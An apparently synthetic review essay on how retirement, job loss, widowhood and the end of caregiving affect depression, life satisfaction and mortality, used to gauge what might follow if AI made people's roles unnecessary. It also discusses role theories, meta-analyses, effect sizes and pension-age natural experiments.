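# Retirement, Lost Roles and Wellbeing: What the Evidence Predicts if AI Makes People Unnecessary

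## What a role is and how its loss is studied

Researchers can't yet observe what happens to people when machines do, on a large scale, what others relied on them for, so they study similar experiences. When people retire, lose a job or stop caring for a relative, others no longer depend on them for something they used to do. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four researchers at Google DeepMind, takes this approach, considering unemployed people alongside retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. How well such groups represent people in an AI economy is an open question. The evidence on them comes from sociology, psychology and epidemiology, which sometimes use different words for the same thing or the same word for different things.

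### Roles and how they end

A role is a position in which other people expect particular things of a person and rely on getting them. Nurse, manager and grandparent who minds the children are roles. *How Does a Family Caregiver's Sense of Role Loss Impact the Caregiving* (Ribeiro, Ho and Senoo, 2021) similarly defines a role as a social position plus the norms for how its holder should behave. Most people hold several roles at once, and some matter more to them than others.

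Role loss is the end of such a position, whether or not the person chose to leave. The more of their identity a person drew from the role, the more they lose with it. In *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability*, a retired nurse said that "you are even a nurse when you are not at work" and found it odd to have stopped being one. Another retiree in the study had disliked their job for years and felt they had lost little of value.

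Losing a role means more than leaving it for an afternoon. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish small daily moves between roles, as when a parent goes to the office and comes home again, from rarer, more lasting ones, as when a wife moves her husband into a nursing home and her daily work of care stops.

Retirement usually means a lasting withdrawal from paid work late in a career, often with a pension. But *Impact of retirement transition on health, well-being and health behaviours*, by Vigezzi, Barbati and colleagues, compared 15 systematic reviews and found no agreed definition. Some studies count people as retired if they draw a pension, others if they have left the labour force, and others if they say they are retired. Three of the reviews gave no definition. Most left out people who retired because of ill health, so their averages exclude many of the people who had the least choice about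 stopping.

Unemployment is narrower. An unemployed person has no job, is available for one and is looking. Labour statisticians class retirees, students and homemakers as "out of the labour force" because they are not seeking work. A retired 62-year-old and an unemployed one may spend their days the same way, but the unemployed one is trying to get a role back.

The end of caregiving has no official category. Caregiving ends when the relative dies, recovers or moves into a care home, or when a grandchild starts school, and the caregiver may hold a paid job throughout. If the relative dies, the loss of the role is hard to separate from the loss of the person. Theorists also disagree about what a caregiver loses. *Continuity and changes in grandchild care and the risk of depression*, on Chinese grandparents, describes two theories. Under role accumulation theory, each extra role adds satisfaction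 and social ties, so losing one should hurt. Under role tension theory, roles compete for time and energy, so losing one may be a relief.

Idleness describes how a person spends a day, not the position that person holds, so an employee with nothing to do may be idle while a retiree with two allotments and a choir is not. Free time does not automatically become leisure. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who wrote that unemployed people "become disheartened, lose their self-respect and their sense of time".

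### Rival accounts of what a loss does

Three theories of ageing give different predictions for what follows the loss of a role. In 1961, Elaine Cumming and William Henry proposed disengagement theory, which holds that older people and society naturally withdraw from each other. They argued that this benefits both sides, because younger people get the positions and deaths among the old cause less disruption. On this view, a shrinking social life is not a sign of a problem. But Cumming and Henry also held that people who give up their central role become demoralised unless they take up other roles that fit a more withdrawn life.

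According to activity theory, which Robert Havighurst developed in the same period, people stay well by doing the opposite and replacing the roles they lose, so a widower should join a group. Critics reply that poor health and lack of money rule out many replacements, and that some older people do not want new challenges.

According to Robert Atchley's continuity theory, people carry their habits, tastes and friendships forward, so the best guide to their life after a loss is their life before it. *Does Retirement Make People Happier?* applies this theory to retirement, which implies that the job was perhaps never the core role, since family and friendship continue. The objection is that people in old age lose jobs, spouses and friends in quick succession, which leaves them less and less to continue.

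Utz, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *The Effect of Widowhood on Older Adults’ Social Participation*, tested competing predictions from the three theories. Disengagement theory predicts that widowed people take part in social life less than married people of the same age, activity theory predicts that they take part more, and continuity theory predicts about the same amount. Six months after the death, widowed people in and around Detroit saw and telephoned friends and relatives more than the married comparison group did, which fits activity theory. They volunteered, went to meetings and attended religious services about as much, which fits continuity theory. Neither result fits disengagement theory. But the extra contact came largely from friends and relatives offering support, not from widowed people finding new roles, and six months is early to judge how people adapt to losing a spouse.

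Role exit theories focus on the process of leaving a role. The sociologist Zena Blau defined an exit as the end of any stable pattern of shared activity between people. Helen Ebaugh added that a person who leaves a central role has to build a new identity that takes the old one into account, so a former nurse differs from someone who never nursed. She found what she called "the vacuum" between the two identities, even among people who left by choice. How hard the exit is depends on how it came about and on which valued roles are open afterwards. These theories fit the findings on retirement more closely than the other accounts do. Retirement does little harm on average, and the harm is concentrated among people who did not choose to stop, whose identity rested on the job or who have nothing to replace it.

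Jahoda's theory is about employment in particular. She helped to study Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. People work for money, the manifest function of a job, but Jahoda argued that a job also has five latent, or unintended, benefits: a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. She thought that people need all five, that nothing else provides them as reliably, and that unemployed people suffer mainly because they have lost them.

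David Fryer replied that this theory makes unemployed people too passive. He argued that losing an income causes distress because it takes away people's control over their lives, leaving them unable to plan, choose or act on the future. Douglas Ezzy also objected, arguing that unemployment hurts because it moves a person from a position that society values to one that it does not. Sage's *Reversing the Negative Experience of Unemployment* presents his explanation alongside the other two.

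The evidence favours a mixture of Jahoda's and Fryer's accounts. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, pooled 106 studies and measured the average gaps between groups in standard deviations (d). Unemployed people scored below employed people on finances (d = 0.73) and on all five latent benefits, from d = 0.39 for social contact to d = 0.94 for status. Together, the six factors accounted for 19% of the variation in mental health. Finances had the strongest separate association with it, closely followed by shared purpose and the timetable, while regular activity had almost none. Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, pooled 90 sources covering 69,723 people and also concluded that Jahoda and Fryer were both right, with money especially closely tied to life satisfaction. These findings are mostly correlations,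 and depression may itself make people worse at keeping a timetable or more inclined to report having none.

Jahoda's theory has trouble explaining why most retirees do not suffer as the unemployed do. Paul and colleagues found that retirees lacked the latent benefits about as much as the unemployed (0.70 below employed people, against 0.61) and had even less social contact. Retirees were well ahead of the unemployed, however, in money (by 0.83) and status (by 0.72). Few samples in the analysis included retirees, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern fits Fryer's and Ezzy's accounts better than Jahoda's. Chan and colleagues add choice as another difference, since unemployment is involuntary by definition and retirement often is not.

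### What researchers measure

We can say whether losing a role harms people only after specifying the harm. Researchers measure depressive symptoms with questionnaires such as the 20-item CES-D or the General Health Questionnaire. They often count the people who score above a cut-off, but a high score is not a clinical diagnosis. Life satisfaction is people's judgment of their lives as a whole against some standard of what a life should be. Daily mood is how people feel from hour to hour, which researchers can measure by asking them to reconstruct a day. Purpose in life is a survey measure of how far people feel their lives have direction and aims. Mortality data come from death records, not from people's own reports.

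Life satisfaction and daily mood can differ, most clearly among the unemployed. They report much lower life satisfaction than people in work, but some studies that Chan and colleagues review find that their average daily mood is about the same. This is because the unemployed enjoy their free time less but have more of it. In an invented example, an employee rates eight working hours at 5 out of 10 and eight free hours at 7, for an average of 6. An unemployed person who rates all sixteen hours at 6 has the same average. If asked about their lives as a whole, the two will answer differently, because they will also consider what they and their neighbours think an adult ought to be doing.

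Other combinations are just as possible. Someone who leaves an exhausting job may have fewer depressive symptoms but also less sense of purpose. Mortality reflects decades of illness, smoking and working conditions, so a bad year after retirement may not measurably change it, and someone who misses a dangerous job may still live longer for having left.

### Separating the loss from its causes

The simplest study compares retirees with workers of the same age on a single date. It will often find the retirees in worse health, but this is very weak evidence that retirement harms health, because poor health can make people retire. This is called reverse causation, because the supposed effect comes first and produces the supposed cause.

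The healthy-worker effect is the same problem in workplace data. Sick people leave jobs or never get them, so those who remain are healthier than the population around them. Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, measured it among Danish electricians because the trade had no generally recognised occupational disease. Men who stayed in the trade had a death rate 40% below that of the general male population, while men who left had a rate 90% above it. Most of this gap comes from differences between the men who stay and those who leave, rather than from the effects of doing the work or giving it up. Electricians who went on long-term sick leave had almost 16 times the death rate of those still working the following year.

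The size of this bias affects how to read any study of retirement and death. Vigezzi and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which people who retired on time appeared to die at 1.56 times the rate of people who kept working. Adjusting for earlier health reduced the figure to 1.12, with a margin of error that included no difference.

A better design follows the same people over time and compares each person with their earlier self. Utz and colleagues used data of this kind, starting with interviews of 1,532 married people in 1987 and 1988. The research team then checked monthly death records and re-interviewed those whose spouses had died, along with married people of the same age, race and sex. Social life had already shrunk before the spouse died, mainly because of the spouse's illness. Without the early interviews, researchers would have taken that low point as normal and misread the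 recovery that followed.

Following people over time does not remove all of the bias, because someone's health can fail between two interviews and push them out of work before anyone records the decline. Adjusting for whether people are still employed does not always fix this. *Unstable hours, unequal health* explains that past work affects health, which then affects later work. Employment is therefore partly a result of the thing under study, and adjusting for it in the usual way can hide a real harm.

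Researchers want a reason to retire that has nothing to do with health, and pension rules provide one. Suppose a state pension starts at 65 and everyone near that age fills in a depression questionnaire on which higher scores are worse. Among people just under 65, 40% have retired. These retirees average 11 points, workers average 6, and the whole age group averages 8. Comparing retirees with workers would suggest that retirement adds 5 points.

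Just over 65, 90% have retired, and the whole age group averages 7.5. Health does not suddenly change on a sixty-fifth birthday, so people on either side of it should be much alike, apart from the retirements that the pension set off. The share in retirement has gone up by 50 percentage points and the average score has gone down by half a point. If the extra retirements caused the whole fall, the effect on each person who retired because of the pension is

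change in average score ÷ change in share retired = −0.5 ÷ 0.5 = −1 point.

Retirement made these people slightly better, although it appeared to make them much worse in the naive comparison. The 5-point gap came from people who had left work early, many because they were already unwell.

The pension-age comparison measures the effect of stopping work only for people who stopped because they reached the pension age. It leaves out the 40% who had already stopped, including anyone forced out by illness or dismissal. It also assumes that reaching the age changes nothing except whether people work, which is doubtful. In a German study that Chan and colleagues cite, people who moved from unemployment into retirement became more satisfied with life, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They already had no job, but the norm to work, the expectation that adults who are able to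 work should have a job, no longer applied to them. Some of the benefit that the comparison attributes to stopping work may therefore come from no longer falling short of this norm.

Studies of job loss use factory closures in a similar way. A closure puts healthy and sick employees out of work together, so their earlier health cannot explain why they lost their jobs.

### Reading an effect size

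A result such as d = 0.2 means that one group's average lies a fifth of a standard deviation from the other's. Textbooks call that small. To see what it means in people, one needs the share of the comparison group above the depression cut-off, and a method that Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested on drug trials. It assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread:

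new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + d)

Here Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If 10% of people are above the cut-off, Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28. Adding 0.2 gives −1.08, and Φ(−1.08) is 0.14. The share above the cut-off rises from 10% to about 14%, or one extra person for every 25 who lose the role.

The same d produces different numbers of people from different starting points:

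| Share above the cut-off before | After d = 0.05 | After d = 0.2 | After d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| 30% | 31.8% | 37.3% | 49.0% |

Furukawa and Leucht compared the method's estimates with the real outcomes of 4,278 patients in ten trials of antipsychotic drugs. The estimates fell within the observed margin of error in 35 of 36 cases, compared with 20 for a rival formula that ignores the starting share. Depression scores in the general population don't fit the formula's assumptions well, because most people score near the bottom and a few score very high, so the figures in the table are approximate. Interpreting a ratio also requires a starting rate. If ten in a thousand people would have died in a given year anyway, a death rate 1.12 times as high means roughly one extra death per thousand that year.

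An average also doesn't show who changed. A d of 0.2 could mean that everyone gets slightly worse, or that nine people in ten do not change and the tenth gets worse by two standard deviations. In the second case, starting again from 10%, nearly 17% would end up above the cut-off, rather than the 14% expected if everyone got slightly worse. The new cases would come from one identifiable tenth of the population.

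## Retirement and depression

Two research teams pooled studies of retirement and depression and reached opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Longitudinal Association Between Retirement and Depression*, combined 25 studies and found slightly more depressive symptoms after retirement (d = 0.044). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.008 to 0.080. Odone, Gianfredi and colleagues (2021), in *Does retirement trigger depressive symptoms?*, combined 41 studies with 557,111 people and found that retirees had 17% lower odds of depression (odds ratio 0.83, interval 0.74 to 0.93). The odds are the number of people with depression divided by the number without it.

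### Why the two averages disagree

Both effects are small. Suppose that 10% of people would score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire if they went on working. With Furukawa and Leucht's method, Li and colleagues' figure becomes

Φ(−1.282 + 0.044) = Φ(−1.238) ≈ 0.108

or 10.8%, which is about 8 more cases for every 1,000 retirees. The ends of the interval give about 1 and 15. For Odone and colleagues, the starting odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. Multiplying by 0.83 gives 0.092, which corresponds to 8.4% of people, or about 16 fewer cases per 1,000 (between 6 and 24). So the disagreement is over whether retirement adds 8 cases per 1,000 or removes 16.

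Study design doesn't explain the difference between the two reviews. Li and colleagues included only longitudinal studies, while about half of the studies in Odone and colleagues' review compared retirees with workers at a single point in time. Such comparisons usually make retirement look worse than it is, because illness pushes people out of work. But when Odone and colleagues kept only the longitudinal studies, the odds ratio moved further from Li's result, to 0.79, and it fell to 0.76 when they kept only high-quality longitudinal studies with validated questionnaires. The single-date studies alone showed no significant association. The longitudinal samples in both reviews range from 458 to 245,082 people, so the teams probably pooled several of the same studies, yet they found associations in opposite directions.

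Li and colleagues expressed all their results as standardised differences in symptoms, whereas Odone and colleagues converted all of theirs into odds ratios, although 19 of their studies had reported regression coefficients. Such a coefficient is often a number of points on a questionnaire, and one point is a much bigger change on a 12-point scale than on a 60-point scale. Odds ratios calculated from these coefficients may therefore not be comparable with one another.

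The two reviews also covered different people. Odone and colleagues left out anyone who retired only because of disability and compared retirees with people still in work. Li and colleagues included involuntary retirement, which had a stronger link with depressive symptoms (d = 0.180) than retirement by choice or at the legal age. They also found that retirement was linked to more symptoms in what they call eastern developed countries (d = 0.126), but in western ones the link was close to zero (d = 0.016, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.055). Of the 41 studies that Odone and colleagues reviewed, 34 came from Europe or the United States and only four from Asia. For western retirees, then, the two reviews differ much less than their overall results do, since Li and colleagues found no clear effect and Odone and colleagues found a small benefit.

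That benefit is less certain than its interval suggests. Eight of the longitudinal analyses behind it used the same European survey, four used the same American one, and three used a cohort of French gas and electricity employees, so many of the same people were counted several times. The results also varied widely. Fifteen studies found significantly less depression after retirement, six found significantly more, and twenty found no significant association. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences instead of chance, was 93%. The 0.83 is therefore an average of many different effects, and the figure for a new group of retirees could easily be higher or lower.

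Research on life satisfaction is no more settled. Vigezzi and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which 47% reported a negative relationship with retirement and 32% a positive one. The pooled correlation was 0.12, with an interval that included zero, and the review mixed retirement itself with anxiety about retiring. *Wellbeing and Retirement in Europe* (2025) reports a larger benefit, d = 0.383, but from only 12 studies, whose effects ranged from 0.01 to 1.17. Most of its studies looked at people only once, and nearly half lacked data on important confounders or did not adjust for them, so it is weak evidence that retiring made people happier.

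### The years before and after

An average over all retirees mixes people who retired last month with people who retired fifteen years ago. Odone and colleagues could not separate them because most studies did not report how long people had been retired. Researchers tried to do so in three later analyses of data from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which has interviewed people aged 50 and over about every two years since 2004. The survey's depression questionnaire, the EURO-D, counts how many of 12 symptoms a person has had in the past four weeks, and a score of four or more suggests depression.

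Mosconi, Vigezzi and colleagues (2023), in *Transition to retirement impact on risk of depression and suicidality*, followed 8,998 people who were employed at their first interview and later retired. They compared the risk of scoring four or more on the depression scale in the year of retirement with the risk in other periods. The risk was 17% higher ten or more years before retirement, 11% lower one year after it, and 9% lower two and three years after, though the confidence interval for the third year included no difference. From the tenth year after retirement, the risk was higher than in the retirement year among former non-manual workers (relative risk 1.21) and people who had retired later than was usual in their country (1.37).

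One EURO-D item covers suicidal feelings and the wish to be dead. Compared with the year of retirement, the risk of reporting them was 33% higher five to nine years before retirement, 30% higher five to nine years after it, and 47% higher ten or more years after it. The risk therefore seems to dip in the year of retirement. Only the figure for ten or more years after retirement exceeds the pre-retirement figure, and the intervals are too wide to confirm that the difference is real.

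Ageing may also explain some of the later rise. Everyone in this analysis retired, so there was no comparison group of the same age still working. Mosconi and colleagues adjusted for chronic illness at each interview, but only for age at the start. Half the sample had retired by 62, and ten years later many would have been widowed or frail whether or not they had retired.

The improvement seems to begin before people stop working. In *Mental health around retirement*, Vo and Phu-Duyen (2023) used SHARE data from 2004 to 2017 and found that workers who would retire within two years scored 0.31 points lower on the EURO-D than other workers, indicating fewer depressive symptoms. Workers four or six years from retirement showed no clear difference. Vo and Phu-Duyen call this fall in depression scores Ashenfelter's dip, after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed that trainees' earnings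 had fallen shortly before they joined a training programme. Most people know roughly when they will retire, and the prospect appears to help. A comparison with the year of retirement, like the one Mosconi and colleagues made, may therefore miss much of the improvement.

How long the relief lasts is less clear than the published conclusions suggest. Vo and Phu-Duyen's model adds the coefficient for having retired at least two years earlier to the coefficient for being retired. The added coefficient is close to zero, which suggests that the benefit of about 0.3 points has neither grown nor faded by then. Vo and Phu-Duyen instead conclude from it that retirement no longer affects mental health after two years.

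Maddock, Simmons and colleagues (2026), in *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health*, followed 10,698 SHARE participants in 20 countries from work into retirement. They found that scores changed little before retirement, fell by 0.07 points a year for the first two years after it, and then rose by 0.09 points a year. However, they appear to report each slope as a change from the previous one, in which case scores level off after two years instead of rising. The pattern also depends on where the model allows the curve to bend. When Maddock and colleagues placed the bends six or ten years either side of retirement, they found no change.

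Maddock and colleagues' pension-age comparison is stronger evidence. They estimate a fall of 0.26 points on the EURO-D depression scale among people who retired because they had reached the official age, almost the same as Vo and Phu-Duyen found with a similar method. EURO-D scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so this is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, or about 20 fewer cases of depression per 1,000 people if 10% would otherwise be depressed. Maddock and colleagues repeated the test with a false pension age, seven years too early, and found no effect, as expected if the method works. However, their participants were younger, healthier and better off than the SHARE respondents they left out, and the result provides little evidence about people who retire early or because of illness.

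Retirement changed symptom scores by about the same amount for people who lived alone as for people who lived with others, although the researchers had suspected it would be harder on those living alone. People living alone did have more symptoms at the start, averaging 2.4 against 1.9.

Other subgroup results from SHARE are less trustworthy. Mosconi and colleagues found a clear short-term benefit only among women, while Maddock and colleagues found improvement after retirement mainly among men. Both teams used the same survey, so their results most likely differ because of chance or modelling choices.

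The evidence from China is less favourable. Xu, Yuan and Wu (2023), in *Association of depressive symptoms with retirement in Chinese employees*, followed 1,390 employees aged 45 and over through four rounds of a national survey between 2011 and 2018. They counted people as depressed if they scored above 12 on a 30-point version of the CES-D. After adjustment for age, education, household spending and chronic illness, retirees had 1.5 times the odds of depression (interval 1.14 to 1.97). At a 10% baseline, that is about 43 more cases per 1,000, several times the estimate from Li and colleagues.

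Xu and colleagues counted people as retired if they had stopped working and had not looked for a job in the past month, which includes people whose health had failed. They did not use the pension age to separate the effect of retiring from its causes. They cite an earlier analysis of the same survey by Zang and colleagues, which found that retirement protected people against depression but covered only married city dwellers without chronic illness. Both results could be right, since the increase in depression that Xu and colleagues found was clearest among people with less schooling, rural residents and people with chronic conditions.

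### Income and the kind of job

Vigezzi and colleagues conclude that mental health tends to improve after retirement among people of higher socioeconomic status and to decline among people of lower status. This conclusion rests largely on a review by Schaap and colleagues of 22 studies, 13 of which found that leaving work did more good, or less harm, to the mental health of higher-status employees. Vigezzi and colleagues rate that review as low quality, so the pattern is plausible but not well established. Better-off retirees can afford to do more with their time, and they also tend to exercise more after retirement, while poorer retirees tend to exercise less.

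Some of the people with the most to gain from retirement had low-status jobs. In the SHARE analysis by Mosconi and colleagues, the short-term fall in depression was clear among former manual workers and the later rise appeared among non-manual ones, although formal tests did not confirm that the groups differed. *Changes of Life Satisfaction in the Transition to Retirement* (Pinquart and Schindler, 2007) found a group of German retirees whose satisfaction jumped when they retired. They were younger and poorer than other retirees, and many had been unemployed.

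These findings are compatible. A warehouse worker with a bad back leaves a harder job than an accountant does but has less to live on afterwards. Whether she ends up less depressed depends on how much relief she gets and how much money she loses, and the loss of money depends heavily on the country. German pensions gave unemployed workers a secure income and a respectable status. In Taiwan, private-sector workers had no retirement cover until a 1984 law, and a national pension followed only in 2008. There is little evidence to separate the effects of income and job quality, as only two of the 41 studies that Odone and colleagues pooled split their results by the work people had left.

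### Who recovers and who does not

People react differently to retirement even within one country and one occupation. Growth mixture modelling can find these differences without researchers choosing in advance which groups to compare. It treats a sample as a mix of hidden groups, each with its own curve over time, and estimates both the curves and each person's probability of belonging to each group. Researchers fit models with two groups, three groups and so on, then keep the one that fits well without needless complexity.

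*Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (Wang, 2007) found three patterns of psychological wellbeing in two samples of American retirees, one of 994 people and one of 1,066. Wellbeing stayed about the same for 69% to 74% of retirees. It dipped and then recovered for 22% to 27%, who were more likely to have health problems or to have retired earlier than they expected. It improved for about 4%, typically after they left stressful jobs.

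None of Wang's groups got worse and stayed worse, but survivor bias, the error that comes from studying only those who remain, could have hidden such a group. Researchers need interviews from before retirement and well after it to trace how someone changes, so people who die, fall seriously ill or stop answering drop out of the sample. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 retirees go into lasting decline, and 60 of them drop out, along with 90 of the other 900. The final sample has 850 people, of whom 40 are in decline. Their share has fallen from 10% to under 5%, and a statistical model may merge so few people into a larger group.

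Losses on this scale do occur. In *Well-being trajectories and dynamic resource shifts in the transitions of retirement*, a study from Taiwan, 1,746 people began drawing a pension during the study period, but nearly a quarter of them had not answered every question on life satisfaction before, during and after retirement, leaving 1,329.

Studies outside the United States find more decline. Pinquart and Schindler followed 1,456 Germans and found that about 76% barely changed when they retired and then slowly became less satisfied. For about 9%, satisfaction fell sharply at retirement but later held steady or improved. In Australia, Heybroek and colleagues (2015) found that 28% of retirees started out satisfied and became less so, while 18% started out dissatisfied and got worse. The group that started out dissatisfied and got worse included many younger people without a partner whose retirement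 had been forced.

Two recent studies also identify groups with lasting decline. *Well-being trajectories and dynamic resource shifts in the transitions of retirement* (2025) found only two patterns in Taiwan. Wellbeing started high and rose in one group, and started low and fell in the other. The second group had worse health, less money, less schooling and less family support. But they were already less satisfied before they retired, and the study had no comparison group that kept working, so it cannot show how much of the later fall came from retirement.

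Wu (2026), in *From work-unit member to social individual*, studied 5,217 retired people aged 60 and over in northeast China, where state employers once provided housing, healthcare and much of social life as well as jobs. Depressive symptoms stayed low in 48.3% of them, rose gradually in 32.7%, fluctuated at a high level in 12.5%, and surged late in 6.5%. The odds of a late surge were 2.87 times as high for people who had stopped work abruptly as for those who had wound down gradually.

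At face value, almost two in five retirees were getting steadily or suddenly worse. But the participants averaged 71 at the first interview, in a country where men retired at 60 and women at 50 or 55, so most had been retired for years. The study therefore tracks ageing among retired people more than retirement itself. The interviews also ran from 2018 to 2023, through the pandemic. People who had retired gradually were younger, richer, better educated and healthier, and Wu relied on their memories of how they had stopped working. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. The bias may also run the other way, because the people Wu excluded or lost from the study had more depressive symptoms at the start than those who stayed.

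### A hated job and a loved job

Retirement can have large effects on individuals that cancel out in the average. If one retiree hated the job and goes from five symptoms on the EURO-D depression scale to two, while another loved the job and goes from two to five, their average stays at 3.5. Half of the pair scores above the cut-off both before and after. An analyst who looked at either figure would report that retirement had no effect. The average would correctly forecast the pair's combined result, but using it to advise either person would be badly wrong.

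Real retirees include both types. One nurse found it odd to no longer be a nurse, while some people in Wang's samples improved after leaving stressful work. The studies cannot show how many retirees belong to each type, and the average depends on those proportions.

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 retirees hated their jobs and improve by 1 point each, that 150 loved theirs and worsen by 1.5 points each, and that the other 600 do not change. The average change is

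(−250 + 225) ÷ 1,000 = −0.025 points

which no survey could tell from zero. Now keep each type's reaction the same but change the mix, so that 100 hated their jobs, 350 loved them and 550 do not change:

(−100 + 525) ÷ 1,000 = +0.425 points

This is a harm of about a fifth of a standard deviation, larger than the benefit in the pension-age comparisons. Retirement has the same effect on each kind of person in both cases, and the results differ only because different people retire.

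The mix of people who retire in ordinary circumstances is probably favourable. *Wellbeing and Retirement in Europe* describes research in which the workers who wanted to retire often had demanding jobs, with little recognition from managers or colleagues. Such people leave when they can afford to, while people who enjoy their work are freer to stay on. That may be why Mosconi and colleagues found the largest long-term rise in depression among late retirees, although some of them may have stayed on because they needed the money. Average results for people who partly chose when to leave are a fair guide to what will happen to others who leave in the same way, but they would be a poor guide if people who love their jobs had to leave at the same time as everyone else.

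## Retirement and mortality

People often say that retirees die soon after they stop working, and some company records seem to support this. In the ten years after retiring at 55, Shell Oil employees in the United States died at 1.89 times the rate of those who kept working, according to *Mortality and life expectancy of professional fire fighters in Hamburg, Germany*. The early retirees who were still alive at 65 then died at 1.37 times the rate of people who retired at 65. The gap also appears in whole populations. In *Trends in mortality by labour market position around retirement ages*, which covers people aged 45 to 64 in three parts of Europe, men without work died at 1.63 times the rate of working men in Turin in the early 2000s, and at 3.80 times the rate in Finland.

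### How illness produces the pattern

The healthy-worker effect can create such gaps even if retiring does no harm at all. Suppose that a firm has 1,000 employees aged 64, of whom 100 are seriously ill. Each year 10% of the ill die and 1% of the healthy die, whether or not they work. At 65, 80 of the ill employees retire, and so do 420 of the healthy ones. In the first year the firm can expect these deaths:

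- retirees: 8 + 4.2 = 12.2 out of 500, or 2.4%
- workers: 2 + 4.8 = 6.8 out of 500, or 1.4%

The retirees die at 1.8 times the rate of the workers. If nobody else retires or falls ill, the ratio will drop to about 1.4 after ten years, because many of the ill retirees will have died by then. If illness made people retire, we would therefore expect deaths to cluster just after retirement, as they do in the Shell figures.

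Differences in health can start long before anyone retires. In *Midlife cardiovascular health factors as predictors of retirement age, work-loss years*, a study of Finnish businessmen, those who retired by 58 had rated their health worse in 1974, at an average age of about 46, than men who worked until 65 or later. People who choose to retire early also tend to differ from other workers beforehand. *Risk factors for voluntary early old-age retirement in middle-aged workers* (Shiri, Poutanen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 studies of 2.27 million people. The rate of voluntary early retirement was 29% higher among people in physically demanding jobs, 14% higher among those with little control over their work, and 10% higher among those who were overweight.

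Some employers make everyone retire at the same age, so illness has less influence on who leaves. *Health status of workers approximately 60 years of age* followed former employees of a Japanese company with compulsory retirement at about 60. Men's death rates were about 40% lower than in the general population, and women's were about 60% lower. Retirement looks protective here because of the healthy-worker effect, in which people fit enough to hold a job tend to have lower death rates than the general population. Some deaths may also be missing, because 13% of the retirees did not answer the company's annual survey.

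*Association between retirement and mortality* (Sewdas, de Wind and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 longitudinal studies and pooled 12. People who retired on time had 1.56 times the death rate of people who worked beyond the usual age, who tend to be unusually fit. Adjusting for earlier health reduced this ratio to 1.12. For early retirement, compared with working until the normal age, the adjusted ratio was 1.05 (interval 0.87 to 1.28). These results show that the 1.56 came largely from poor adjustment, but they don't prove that retirement is harmless, because both adjusted intervals allow a death rate up to 28% higher. The review also left out people on disability pensions. An older review of 13 studies, which Vigezzi and colleagues summarise, included people who stopped working because their health was failing, and it concluded that retirement was a risk factor for death.

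Some observational results still favour working longer. *Association of retirement age with mortality* (2016) covers 2,956 Americans who were working in 1992 and later retired completely. Among those who said health played no part in their decision, each extra year of work was associated with an 11% lower risk of death. But people can truthfully say this and still be less healthy than colleagues who keep working. The estimate is also implausibly large as an effect of work, since it implies that retiring five years later would cut the risk by 44%. Hoertel, Sanchez Rico and colleagues (2022), in *Retirement age does not modify the association of prior working conditions*, followed 13,378 French workers for 15 years and found no link between retirement age and mortality after adjustment, though poor working conditions before retirement did predict death.

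### What happened when pension rules moved people

Pension rules allow a stronger test, as they do for depression. Americans can first claim Social Security, the state pension, at 62, and about a third do so immediately. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2016), in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, used death certificates from 1979 to 2012 to count deaths by month of age. Deaths normally rise smoothly with age, but male deaths jumped by about 2% in the month men turned 62. There was no jump at 61 or 63, so birthdays don't explain it. Fitzpatrick and Moore also tested every month of age from 57 to 67 and found the largest jump at 62. According to Purdue University, where Moore works, there was no jump at 62 before the 1960s, when men could not yet claim the pension at that age.

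Men and women claimed the pension at similar rates, and neither group's household income or health insurance changed noticeably at 62. But the share of men in the labour force fell by 8.2 percentage points, while women's hardly moved, and deaths among women did not reliably increase. Among 13 groups of men, the rise in deaths was also generally larger where more men stopped work. This suggests that stopping work mattered more than drawing a pension. If the whole rise in deaths fell on the men who stopped, their own risk rose by

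1.9% ÷ 0.082 ≈ 23%

The estimated rise in mortality is 17% if the calculation uses the 10.9-percentage-point rise in the share of men who called themselves retired. At a starting rate of 15 deaths a year per 1,000 men, a 20% rise means three more deaths a year per 1,000. Fitzpatrick and Moore estimate that such a rise would shorten these men's lives by about three months if it lasted until age 66.

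Chronic lung disease, lung cancer and traffic accidents made up almost half of the increase. Lung cancer doesn't develop and kill within a month, so some of the men who died must already have been ill. Stopping work may have hastened their deaths.

The Austrian experiment changed the age at which people could stop work by much more. In 1988, during a steel crisis, the government extended unemployment benefits from one year to four in 28 regions for people aged 50 and over who had worked for 15 of the past 25 years. Men there could leave work at 55 and live on benefits until their pension began at 60, whereas men elsewhere had to wait until 58. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2019) compared these regions with others, leaving out steelworkers because they had a separate scheme. The study used social security records to follow 358,694 men and 162,979 women up to age 73.

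Eligible men left work 0.458 years earlier, about five and a half months, and were 0.67 percentage points more likely to die before 73. For each full year of earlier retirement, that comes to

0.67 ÷ 0.458 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

or 5.5% more than the usual risk of about 27%. Each year also shortened men's lives by 2.2 months, counting only deaths before 73. A simple comparison of early and late retirees put the extra risk at 2.4 points, so much of that gap seems to reflect illness that came first. Eligible women left work eight and a half months earlier, but their mortality did not change.

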